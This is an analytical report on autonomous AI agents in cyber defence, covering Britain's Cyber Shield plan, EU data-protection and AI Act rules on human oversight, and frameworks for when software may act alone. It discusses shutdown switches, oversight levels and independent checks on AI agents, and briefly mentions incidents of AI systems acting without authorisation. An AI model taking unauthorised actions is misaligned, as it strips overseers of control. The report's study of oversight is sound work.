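The agencies conclude that organisations should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. This advice is sensible for office work, where delay mostly costs money. During an attack, delay can also let the intruder do more harm, so the principle does not determine whether software should isolate a machine immediately or wait for approval.

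The agencies tell organisations to plan for an attacker taking over an agent, but they set no rules for when an agent may respond to an attack on something else. They also recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That default is safe for a purchasing agent, because an invoice can wait until morning, but at a clinic with no night staff, an agent that stops at 2 a.m. leaves the intruder free to continue.

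The agencies also do not limit how many approvals one person may handle, so the duty manager with 120 requests could comply with the approval rule by approving them all without reading them.

In August the NCSC followed with its own interim guidance, prompted by several incidents in which AI systems had acted in ways nobody had authorised. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then apply stronger controls the more freely it acts. The NCSC also advises them not to rely on the AI model's built-in safety features, and to have a way to shut an agent down. That shutdown mechanism needs testing, as the failure of Cloudflare's killswitch showed. If the agent is defending a network, staff must also be ready to take over its work when they turn it off.

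### Red and blue agents in the Cyber Shield plan

Cyber Shield is a planned national defence system that the NCSC is developing with Britain's technology ministry. The NCSC set out the details on 7 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. It argued that AI had cut some of an attacker's work from weeks to minutes and that fully autonomous attacks would follow. SecurityWeek reported that the NCSC had not yet seen a real-world attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

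The plan's terms come from security exercises, in which a red team attacks an organisation and a blue team defends it. Red agents would search an organisation's systems for weaknesses, while blue agents would defend the systems in real time, including by containing intruders and eventually fixing the weaknesses. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), the agents would do this "without necessarily needing human intervention", within limits that their owners, government bodies or regulators set.

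The NCSC lists six functions that the system will need:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough for owners to let it make significant changes to live systems
- Agents in different organisations that can identify and trust one another
- Automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities
- Information-sharing between organisations to detect and contain attackers
- Automated scanning of important British Internet addresses for exposed flaws
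- Rapid nationwide measures, such as blocking known malicious domains and networks

Automated scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The agents would therefore start by identifying vulnerabilities and take on repairs later.

Each organisation would keep control of its own agents. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, a system's owners authorise agents to change it in real time. A hospital could presumably let its agents isolate office laptops but forbid them to touch the pharmacy's computers. Staff would then not have to approve each isolation, so the human would be on the loop at most.

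It is less clear who would control a nationwide measure. Infosecurity Magazine and ITPro describe national operations controlled by individual organisations, while Computer Weekly describes agents that could act either on behalf of the UK or under an organisation's control. If the system blocked a domain that attackers had taken over but that a hospital's supplier also used, a hospital with control could refuse the block and accept the risk. If the agent were acting on behalf of the UK, the hospital might have to ask a national body for an exception while its deliveries were delayed.

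The NCSC gave no timetable for the July plan. In May, the head of its parent agency, GCHQ, described a capability that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

### Practitioners' doubts

Security practitioners welcomed the ambition but doubted that organisations were ready for it. Most of those quoted in Computer Weekly work for security vendors, so they have an interest in how Britain builds the system, but their objections are specific.

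Michael Adjej of Illumio said that old equipment and slow patching would keep many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed, and that public bodies might struggle to sustain the cost. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that attackers usually get in through weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems. He argued that national automation can only be as good as each organisation's view of its own risks, which is similar to Vakulov's concern about uneven telemetry.

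Pete Luban of AttackIQ thought the hardest part would be getting government and companies to share intelligence that others could trust and act on. The plan depends on this sharing because agents in one organisation are supposed to learn from attacks on another.

Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would rank and resolve the findings of a large-scale scanner, or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". If a hospital's staff can repair 50 flaws a month, and red agents raise the number they learn of each month from 100 to 300, the share left unrepaired at the end of the month would rise from 50% to about 83%. Until blue agents can repair flaws safely, Cyber Shield could therefore lengthen the repair queue and give more influence to whatever ranks it.

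### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

On 21 September 2026, the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically* by David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political.

Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, because the exploit runs or the malware contacts the attacker's server. An AI agent can use that clear signal to keep trying until it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders often have no such signal. They also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad patch can cut off remote staff and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business.

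Chismon concludes that a person must weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between a successful attack and a failed defence that shut down the company's computers, except that only the defender would be available to hear their complaints.

The signal was missing in the QNET incident, where nobody could tell whether isolating the machine had prevented further harm. An agent trained on such cases might learn to treat every isolation as a success.

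Red agents could supply part of the signal. If a red agent's attack works before a repair and fails afterwards, the repair has stopped at least that attack. A separate test could check that staff can still sign in and open patients' records. Neither test would find every side effect, as CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's hidden faults showed. Still, it looks as if research could make the signal for repairs clearer. Chismon likewise expects defence by agents to become possible with time and research.

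His remark about boards also points to a weakness in human review. A board may blame the manager for a mistaken shutdown but blame the attacker for damage done while the manager waits, so holding managers accountable for each action could make them too reluctant to act.

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. For other uses, he proposes judging the risk of automation by an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one office laptop would normally be low risk by all five measures. Cloudflare's December change was easy to reverse, but it reached the whole network and had an effect that nobody predicted, so judging it by reversibility alone would have understated the risk.

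All five criteria describe what might happen if software acts, and none covers the harm of waiting. On these criteria alone, software that isolates a critical server will always look dangerous, even when an intruder is about to encrypt that server.

Chismon says organisations cannot wait for agents to protect them and should keep improving their security "the traditional way". His advice is for the present, and he does not reject Cyber Shield, which his agency is building.

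### Whether May's caution and July's ambition conflict

The three texts ask people to make different decisions at different times:

| | May guidance | Cyber Shield plan | September article |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decide | Which tasks are low-risk and which actions need approval | What limits the agents work within | Whether a defensive action is worth its risk |
| Who decides | Designers or operators of the system | Owners, government bodies or regulators | A person who answers for the action |
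| When they decide | Before use, and again before each high-impact action | Before the agents start work | Before each action |
| Which agents | Those that organisations adopt now | Those that Britain hopes to develop | Those available now |

The texts do not conflict on much of what Cyber Shield would do first. An agent that scans for exposed flaws and reports them changes nothing on the network. If its access is limited and its findings are well protected, this scanning could count as a low-risk task under the May guidance. In its summary of that guidance, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC also says that agents can be useful in cyber defence.

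The later stages are harder to reconcile with the May guidance. Significant real-time changes to a power company's or hospital's systems are not low-risk tasks, and the six agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand. The blue agents could comply if an owner's general permission counted as that approval. The more natural reading is that it does not, because the agencies call for approval checkpoints within an agent's work and Chismon wants a person to weigh each action. On that reading, an agent that relied on permission given months earlier to isolate a hospital server would break the May guidance.

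The May guidance allows for this to change, because the agencies attribute their caution to the immaturity of current practices and standards. The NCSC says Cyber Shield requires reliable AI. The two documents are consistent if agents gain authority only after they have proved reliable. However, neither the agencies nor the published accounts of Cyber Shield define how reliable an agent must be. Microsoft does give a threshold of 99% precision for isolating devices.

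National blocking of known malicious domains falls between the two cases. Software can work from a list that people have checked, and it can remove a block quickly. But one wrong entry would affect the whole country at once unless operators released blocks in stages.

British work since September has focused on research and trials. In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its list of open research problems (Paul J and Brad A, 2026, *Introducing a new AI chapter in the NCSC research problem book*). The chapter may be the agenda on AI for cyber defence that the agency had promised a month earlier. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes a joint unit of the NCSC and the technology ministry that is testing frontier models in the government's defences.

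Peter Haigh of the NCSC wrote both the July plan and the agency's 1 December warning about AI's growing ability to attack. The warning's advice on Internet exposure and patching does not depend on autonomous agents. The FBI did not co-write the May guidance, but its call for automated containment need not contradict that guidance if fixed rules carry out the containment and no language model plans it.

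### Dividing help between organisations

The May guidance does not cover how to divide help between organisations. The agencies say to watch for bias in an agent's outputs, but they do not ask anyone to compare how well agents protect different groups. These omissions are reasonable in guidance on adopting agents safely within one organisation, but an organisation could follow every recommendation and still run an agent that neglects its least visible customers.

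Chismon's criteria also apply to one action at a time. A hospital could use criticality to decide which of its own machines to protect most carefully, but a response crew could not use it to decide whether to go to the hospital or the bank first. He wants people involved because defensive mistakes have serious consequences and someone must be accountable for them. In Martin's report, Chismon does not give Vakulov's reason, that software may send help to the wrong organisations.

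Cyber Shield comes closest to a rule for allocating help, because the NCSC plans to start with government and critical sectors, where it expects the greatest and quickest benefit. The GCHQ director's list of sectors includes healthcare and finance, so the hospital and the bank could be early users. A human-rights charity probably would not be, even if spies attacked it often. The NCSC would then move to "commercially scalable" systems, and if access depends on payment, the charity could wait even longer.

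This order governs who receives the agents first, but the published accounts of the plan contain no rule for who receives help first during an emergency. Software agents can run in many organisations at once, so they may ease the shortage of analysts. Each organisation still needs staff who can attend in person to a machine that will not start and decide whether to keep a service running. If ten hospitals needed the same specialist crew and each had its own agents, the agents could produce good reasons for sending the crew to each hospital, and someone with authority over the crew would have to choose.

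Nationwide blocking also affects people who have no agent. If Cyber Shield blocked a network whose subscribers share addresses, it could cut off many innocent users along with one attacker. The owners of the protected systems would control their agents, but the accounts of the plan do not mention any way for the blocked subscribers to challenge the decision.

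## European law on automated decisions and human oversight

EU law can compel organisations to keep people in charge of automated defence, while the NCSC and its allies can only advise them to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts automated decisions about people. The AI Act of 2024 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them for human oversight. Both laws support a human role in some security actions, but neither normally requires a person to decide which organisation gets help first.

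### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives individuals, but not companies, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats the article as a prohibition in principle, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows. An employer must therefore comply even if no employee objects.

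Security software can take or recommend actions that differ greatly in how far they meet these conditions:

| Action | About a natural person? | Serious enough effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling an employee's account | Yes | Depends on how long it lasts and what the employee loses | Sometimes |
| Blocking a shared Internet address | Doubtful | Usually not, unless it cuts people off from an essential service | Rarely |
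| Sending a response crew to one company before another | No | Possibly, but for a company | Normally not |

If software suspends an employee's account after a suspicious sign-in and an analyst restores it within an hour, the effect is probably too small for Article 22 to apply. A contractor who cannot work or earn for two weeks has a much stronger case. Restoring accounts quickly can therefore keep a mistaken suspension from having a significant enough effect to fall under the article. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers it suspected of fraud, because Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part.

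**Blocking a shared address.** The CJEU held in *Breyer* (2016) that a changing Internet address can be personal data if a website has a legal way to identify the visitor through the Internet provider. But when hundreds of subscribers share an address, the provider also needs technical details of the connection to tell them apart, and the block is not aimed at any one of them. People who share an address are therefore less able to show that the decision was about them, and they are also more likely to be blocked. Most blocks have minor effects, such as ten minutes without access to a shop's website, but someone who cannot reach a benefits office's website on the last day for claims may lose a month's income.

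Article 22 protects natural persons, not companies, so it does not normally apply to a decision to send a response crew to the bank before the hospital. The hospital's patients may suffer badly from the delay, but the software ranked the hospital's systems and did not evaluate the patients. Article 22 could apply if the company were a self-employed person, or if the software ranked individuals, such as activists asking for help with hacked phones. Vakulov cites Article 22 in support of human oversight, but his main complaint is about help for clinics, charities and small providers, which the article does not normally cover.

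Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on Shufa* lists three exceptions to Article 22. An organisation may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis for suspending employees, because few can freely refuse their employer. An employer could argue that instant suspension is necessary for the employment contract, but the argument is hard to sustain if an analyst could have approved the action in time. The GDPR's introductory recitals mention keeping a service secure and reliable as a possible purpose for a law authorising automated decisions, so a country could expressly permit automatic suspension during attacks.

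An organisation that relies on a contract or consent for an automated decision must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. All of this can happen after the software has acted. In these cases, the GDPR requires only that a human can reverse a suspension, not that one approves it beforehand, so it gives little support to Vakulov's heading, which describes a human in the loop as "mandatory".

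The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wants to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the proposal would replace the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early compromise draft in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council agreed its position in October 2026 and still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament adopt a new text.

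### SCHUFA and software that only advises

A vendor might try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to its customer. The CJEU rejected a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving SCHUFA's score. When OQ asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave only a general explanation.

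SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because lenders chose whether to grant loans. According to the National Law Review, the Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

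The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation but would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA, which would know, would owe a much less detailed explanation. The Court sent OQ's case back to the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role and whether an exception applied, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains.

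The same reasoning could apply to a security vendor that scores employees for signs that they or an intruder are misusing their accounts. If an employer routinely suspends anyone who scores above 80, the vendor's score could be the automated decision, even though the employer's analyst carries out the suspension. Describing the product as decision support would not change this, because the classification depends on how customers use the score, which the vendor may not know.

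The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the rate of agreement alone would be a poor test. Suppose two employers each receive 100 high scores and suspend 97 of the accounts. At the first, intruders had taken over 97 accounts, and the analysts correctly cleared the other three. At the second, intruders had taken over only 80, so the analysts wrongly suspended at least 17 of the 20 innocent employees. Analysts at both employers agreed with the software 97% of the time, but only those at the first were checking it properly. An employer that wants to prove its analysts decide for themselves therefore needs evidence of what they do when the score is wrong. Planted errors like those in Microsoft's phishing trial could provide it.

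SCHUFA supports Vakulov's suspicion that software can decide while appearing to assist. The ruling broadens who counts as making a decision about a person, but it does not extend Article 22 to decisions about companies or software flaws. An EPSS score rates a CVE, not a person, so it falls outside the ruling however closely a repair team follows it. The overloaded SOC with 840 unread alerts depends on a ranking in the same way, but a clinic neglected because of that ranking cannot use SCHUFA to challenge it.

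### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU considered what a person may learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found their creditworthiness too low. The customer asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, how it had reached this result.

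The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula or the algorithm would not be enough. The agency might, for example, explain how far different data would have changed the result. A comparable explanation for an employee whose account was suspended could be: "The software suspended your account because it signed in from a new country and then renamed 400 files. It would not have acted on the sign-in alone."

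Such an explanation would help an employee who had renamed the files for a good reason, but it could also help an intruder or a dishonest employee learn to avoid detection. The Court addressed a similar conflict over trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's right to know. A security vendor could ask for the same treatment of its detection rules, but on this reasoning it could not refuse every explanation by calling the rules confidential.

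The right to an explanation does little during an incident, because organisations normally have a month to answer a request and an intruder may need only minutes. Explanations are more useful afterwards, when a pattern of bad ones can reveal a faulty rule. Here too, the protection covers only individuals, so the judgment does not entitle a charity to learn why a response crew went elsewhere.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

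The AI Act starts from the risk of a system rather than from a decision about a particular person. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that makes it, to design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
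- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements are more specific than Vakulov's demand for human oversight, but they do not include prior approval. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) note in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. They propose allowing it where people are physically too slow, such as in preventing a cascading electrical failure, and requiring human approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring a service. The Act itself does not make this distinction. A human on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if the person has the means to understand, override and stop the system.

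Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, given how often the analysts in Microsoft's trial accepted false reassurance. A provider could warn users about it without showing that those users catch any mistakes. However, Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could rely on that word to ask for test results, or to object if a company gave one manager 120 requests to approve in an hour. The article sets no workload limit or minimum error detection rate for overseers.

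The stop button also raises a design problem for software that isolates machines to contain an attack. Stopping the software could leave those machines offline and keep a hospital's pharmacy closed, or it could reconnect them and let the intruder back in. The provider would have to decide in advance which outcome is the safe state, or let the hospital choose for each machine.

### The cybersecurity exclusion

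Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 gives a water-pressure monitor and a fire-alarm controller in a data centre as examples, but says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. On this reading, a water company's automatic containment software could cut machines off the network without its maker having to meet Article 14.

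The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 follow the recital. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system is high-risk under this heading only if it is a safety component, serves one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and is used by an organisation that the state has designated as a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large electricity company but not at a small one. Hospitals and banks are not on the list, although AI in medical devices can be high-risk under a separate part of the Act.

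In one of the European Commission's examples, software that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders is not high-risk. However, that software only alerts security staff and works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. McCann FitzGerald's high-risk examples include a system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor functions such as load distribution and shutdown procedures. The examples do not show whether security software is high-risk if it can itself disconnect a machine that controls the grid.

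The wording of the Act gives some reason to treat such software as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component partly by its purpose and partly by the consequences of its failure. Under the second test, a component qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this test can include systems that nobody designed for safety. The amended Article 6 also provides that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", with no exception for cybersecurity. In EU law, a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it.

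However, the high-risk list covers systems *intended* as safety components, and a security vendor can argue that its product has a different purpose. EU lawmakers also meant the 2026 definition to keep the category from growing too wide. The safer reading is therefore that software that watches for intruders and raises alerts falls outside the high-risk category. The case for excluding software that could black out a town by isolating the wrong server is much weaker. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation, so they will not settle the question.

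The exclusion also affects protection against feedback loops. Article 15 requires high-risk systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs will distort their later inputs. This requirement does not apply to cybersecurity software that is not high-risk. The 2026 amendments let makers and users of other AI systems process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct certain biases, and they mention cases where outputs influence later inputs. But the European Union states that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias. The permission also concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights, so it would not necessarily help an auditor who wanted to compare banks with clinics.

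Security software could still be high-risk because the Act's list also includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. This might cover a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats. A tool that only looks for hijacked accounts fits that category less well, because it is meant to find intruders, not evaluate staff.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. For the listed uses, including critical infrastructure and employment, the amendments postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they postponed it from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendments did not change Article 14. A system already on the market by the relevant date remains exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Security vendors often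 update their products, so they may dispute which updates are significant enough to end the exemption.

The Act's high-risk list includes AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency first responders, such as police, firefighters and ambulances, so this software will need human oversight under Article 14. A company's cyber response crew probably does not count as a first responder, because the category concerns people's access to essential services. Article 14 therefore probably will not require human oversight of software that decides which of two hospitals gets a crew to restore its records, even if patients at both are in danger.

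## Dividing decision rights over response resources

EU law leaves organisations largely free to choose who decides where response crews go, and whether software may make that decision. Organisations therefore have to assign decision rights, the recognised authority to make, change or overrule a given decision, themselves. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 divide these rights between people and software. Both mainly concern actions inside one organisation, so they are better suited to isolating a machine than to dispatching a crew.

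### The reversibility rule

Badlani and Bansal, who work in security at the software companies Figma and Webflow, sort response actions by how hard a mistake would be to undo rather than by how serious the alert looks. They assign software the reversible, high-volume work, such as triaging alerts, looking up threat intelligence, correlating logs and drafting detection rules. People keep actions that are hard to reverse and have wide effects, such as revoking privileged credentials, isolating production machines, blocking network segments and deleting data.

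None of the actions on the software list stops an intruder. Isolating an ordinary office laptop is on neither list, but the rule would let software do it if staff could quickly reconnect the laptop, as when Defender isolated a device at QNET in about two minutes. Triage belongs less clearly on the software list, because an analyst can reopen an alert that software wrongly closed but cannot recover the hours the intruder gained before then.

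Badlani and Bansal propose that an AI agent start in "shadow mode", in which it makes a recommendation on every alert but takes no action. The team compares these recommendations with its own decisions. Once the agent's accuracy on one type of alert passes a set threshold, it may act alone on that type only.

Accuracy is a poor threshold when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 alerts come from attacks, an agent that closes every alert is 99% accurate but misses every attack. The team should instead measure the share of attacks the agent misses. As a rule of thumb, an agent that has missed none of *n* attacks could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 attacks without a miss, far more than a clinic is likely to have on record.

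Granting authority by alert type gives some protection during a zero-day attack, because an agent has no authority over an alert type it has never handled. But a new attack can set off a familiar alert, and the agent would then act with authority granted for its record against older attacks. Badlani and Bansal base the rule on their own experience and on vendors' figures, and they cite no trial that compares it with another way of dividing the work.

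### Ghanem's levels and roles

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats reversibility as the most important of five criteria. The paper defines five levels of autonomy for actions in building, defending and testing software:

| Level | What software and people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts, perhaps with information from software | None given |
| L1, advisory | Software proposes, and a person decides and acts | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
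| L2, approved | Software acts after a person approves the particular action | Isolating a production machine that cannot be restored automatically |
| L3, bounded | Software acts within limits set beforehand, while a person can veto and later audits a sample | Blocking an address for a limited time |
| L4, full | Software acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Ranking alerts |

L2 puts a human in the loop, and L3 puts a human on the loop. Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are about which arrangement people mean, and that the choice between them should depend on the action.

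Besides reversibility, the level depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether there is time for a competent person to review the action. It also depends on whether an attacker could manipulate the software's inputs, and on whether anything independent of the software can check its work. When the decision cannot wait for a review, the choice is between L3 and not automating the action.

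Ghanem proposes measuring a check's independence by comparing how often it misses the ranking software's own errors with how often it misses errors planted by testers. A second model that misses 30% of the software's errors but 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3, whereas an independent checker would have a ratio of about 1. A checker that learned from the same telemetry could easily fail this test, because the data that led the software to score a clinic too low would mislead the checker too. People can also fail it, especially if they see the software's result before forming their own judgment.

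The levels involve three human roles. An operator approves or performs individual actions. A supervisor watches the actions software takes within its limits and can stop them. An accountable owner sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome at every level. Changing the limits, retraining a model and switching off a safeguard always require a human decision.

Ghanem allows full autonomy for ranking alerts because a ranking changes nothing on the network. That is reasonable if analysts eventually read every alert, but not in the overloaded SOC with 840 unread ones. Ghanem does ask for audits of "ranking drift", but checking for changes in the ranking could miss a skew that was there from the start.

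Ghanem acknowledges that the framework is an argument and has not been tested. Few systems have exercised the kind of authority it describes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within narrow limits. Neither of those two had been through a controlled comparison of outcomes in live use.

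### Undoing a password change, an isolation and a dispatch

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on where it happens. If software revokes an employee's password and a new one arrives automatically, the employee loses a few minutes. Badlani and Bansal describe workplaces where replacing the password takes a support ticket and two business days. An employee locked out on a Friday evening might not get back in until Tuesday.

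*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever took the action can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The support ticket fails the second condition. Designers can sometimes choose a milder action instead. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes an AI agent for SOCs, classifies ending a login session as reversible and destroying a credential as irreversible. The agent may take only reversible actions on its own, and each comes with a script that undoes it with one click.

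A script can isolate a hospital server and reconnect it just as quickly, but it cannot give patients the doses they missed while the pharmacy's records were offline. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that organisations should describe an undo by its consequences, not by the command that performs it. They should require more evidence and independent review before taking actions whose effects are harder to repair.

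Undoing an action can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes someone else had made since. Hospital staff who restored a server from an earlier copy could lose prescriptions in the same way. Ghanem would let software isolate a production machine at L3 only if the organisation had tested automatic restoration, and would otherwise require approval at L2. For the pharmacy's server, that test should cover the pharmacy's work as well as the network connection.

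Some designers reduce reversibility to a number. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) assigns a score of 0.90 to undoing a configuration change and 0.10 to restarting a service, based on 30 past recoveries. A formula combines this score, *r*, with the number of things the action could affect, *B*:

confidence = 1 − (*B* / largest *B* among the options) × (1 − *r*)

Software acts alone if the score is at least 0.6. A restart that affects 40% as much as the widest-reaching option scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, so it goes ahead. If engineers delete the wider option and the restart becomes the widest, its score falls to 0.10 and a person must decide, even though the restart is no riskier than before. Measuring *B* on a fixed scale would avoid this.

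Careful reviewers can disagree about what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that AI agents use, and one of them then reviewed 150 with an AI's help. Of the 148 that received a second rating, only 75 matched the draft, and most of the others were rated harder to undo. They had not fully settled whether to count what outsiders might have seen, or who would have to carry out the recovery.

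The hardest case is a crew sent to the wrong client. A manager can recall the crew but cannot recover the lost hours, which gave an intruder at another client more time. The client expecting the crew may also have cancelled its own contractor. A strict reversibility rule would therefore require a person to approve every dispatch. But waiting for approval also loses hours, so both choices are irreversible and the rule is no help in choosing between them. The service needs to estimate the harm from each.

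### Three crews for six clients

Suppose a security service has three crews and six clients exposed to the same zero-day. Its software estimates the probability that attackers have already broken in at each client:

| Client | Telemetry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 0.8 |
| B | Good | 0.7 |
| C | Good | 0.6 |
| D | Poor | 0.3 |
| E | Poor | 0.3 |
| F | Poor | 0.2 |

If the scores are right and a crew always finds an intruder who is there, sending the crews to A, B and C yields 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 expected finds. Reserving the third crew for a client drawn at random from D, E and F, whose average score is about 0.27, lowers the expected number by about 0.33, to 1.77.

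However, the low scores may reflect poor telemetry. If the true probability is 0.6 everywhere, both plans yield 1.8 expected finds, so the reserve doesn't reduce the total. The reserve also lets the service learn about clients it rarely sees. Suppose managers think it equally likely that the scores are right and that the true probability is 0.6 everywhere. Finding an intruder at the randomly chosen client would raise the chance that the 0.6 figure is right from 50% to about 69%, and finding none would lower it to about 35%. One visit provides only weak evidence, but several such results would justify changing the ranking.

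The reserve increases the expected number of finds only if the poorly observed clients are in more danger than C. If attackers preferred those clients and their true probability was 0.9, the reserve would yield 2.4 finds instead of 2.1. The service has to draw the client at random for the same reason that police need random checks.

The loss also depends on how soon the crews are free again. If each visit takes eight hours, the crews reach all six clients within 16 hours under either plan and can expect 2.9 finds in total if the scores are right. The reserve then only delays C's visit by eight hours and brings another client's forward. With 60 clients, the last would wait almost a week, and the reserve might be the only way for a client near the bottom of the list to get help in time.

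Firefighters hold back crews for a different purpose, to be ready for the next fire. The National Interagency Fire Center's *National Interagency Standards for Resource Mobilization* (2026) lets each American region keep a minimum number of crews for new fires, called its drawdown level. In a national shortage, coordinators can also designate a "ready reserve" of crews that may already be working at a fire but must be able to leave for another in less than two hours. A cyber response service could do the same by marking the crew at client C as the first to move if a worse case comes up.

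Paying for experts who may not be needed is expensive, but their unused time can still be useful. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) describes a €36 million scheme, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, that pays private companies to help with major incidents. Users can convert unused expert days into preparation for future incidents.

### Setting and changing the aim of the ranking

The six-client example treats every break-in as equally harmful. Suppose D is a hospital and the service multiplies each probability by the harm a break-in would do. If harm at the hospital counts double, its score rises from 0.3 to 0.6, level with C, and if it counts triple, the score rises to 0.9 and the hospital comes first. The service cannot determine from telemetry whether harm at the hospital should count double or triple.

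In practice, the software's vendor often sets such weights. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the system that orders incidents for tens of thousands of Microsoft Defender customers. The system gives more weight to rare signals, then multiplies each signal's weight by a factor between 0.1 and 2 that Microsoft's researchers choose. Experts compared the system's top ten incidents with their own top ten in 1,000 organisations. Without Microsoft's factors or a cap on rare signals, 78.6% of the system's choices matched. Adding the factors raised this to 90.3%, and then adding the cap raised it to 92.8%.

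The factors clearly help, but Microsoft keeps them secret. It has built a way for customers to adjust the weights themselves but has not switched it on. Freitas and colleagues tested rankings only within each organisation's queue, so their results do not show whether the same method would divide crews fairly between organisations.

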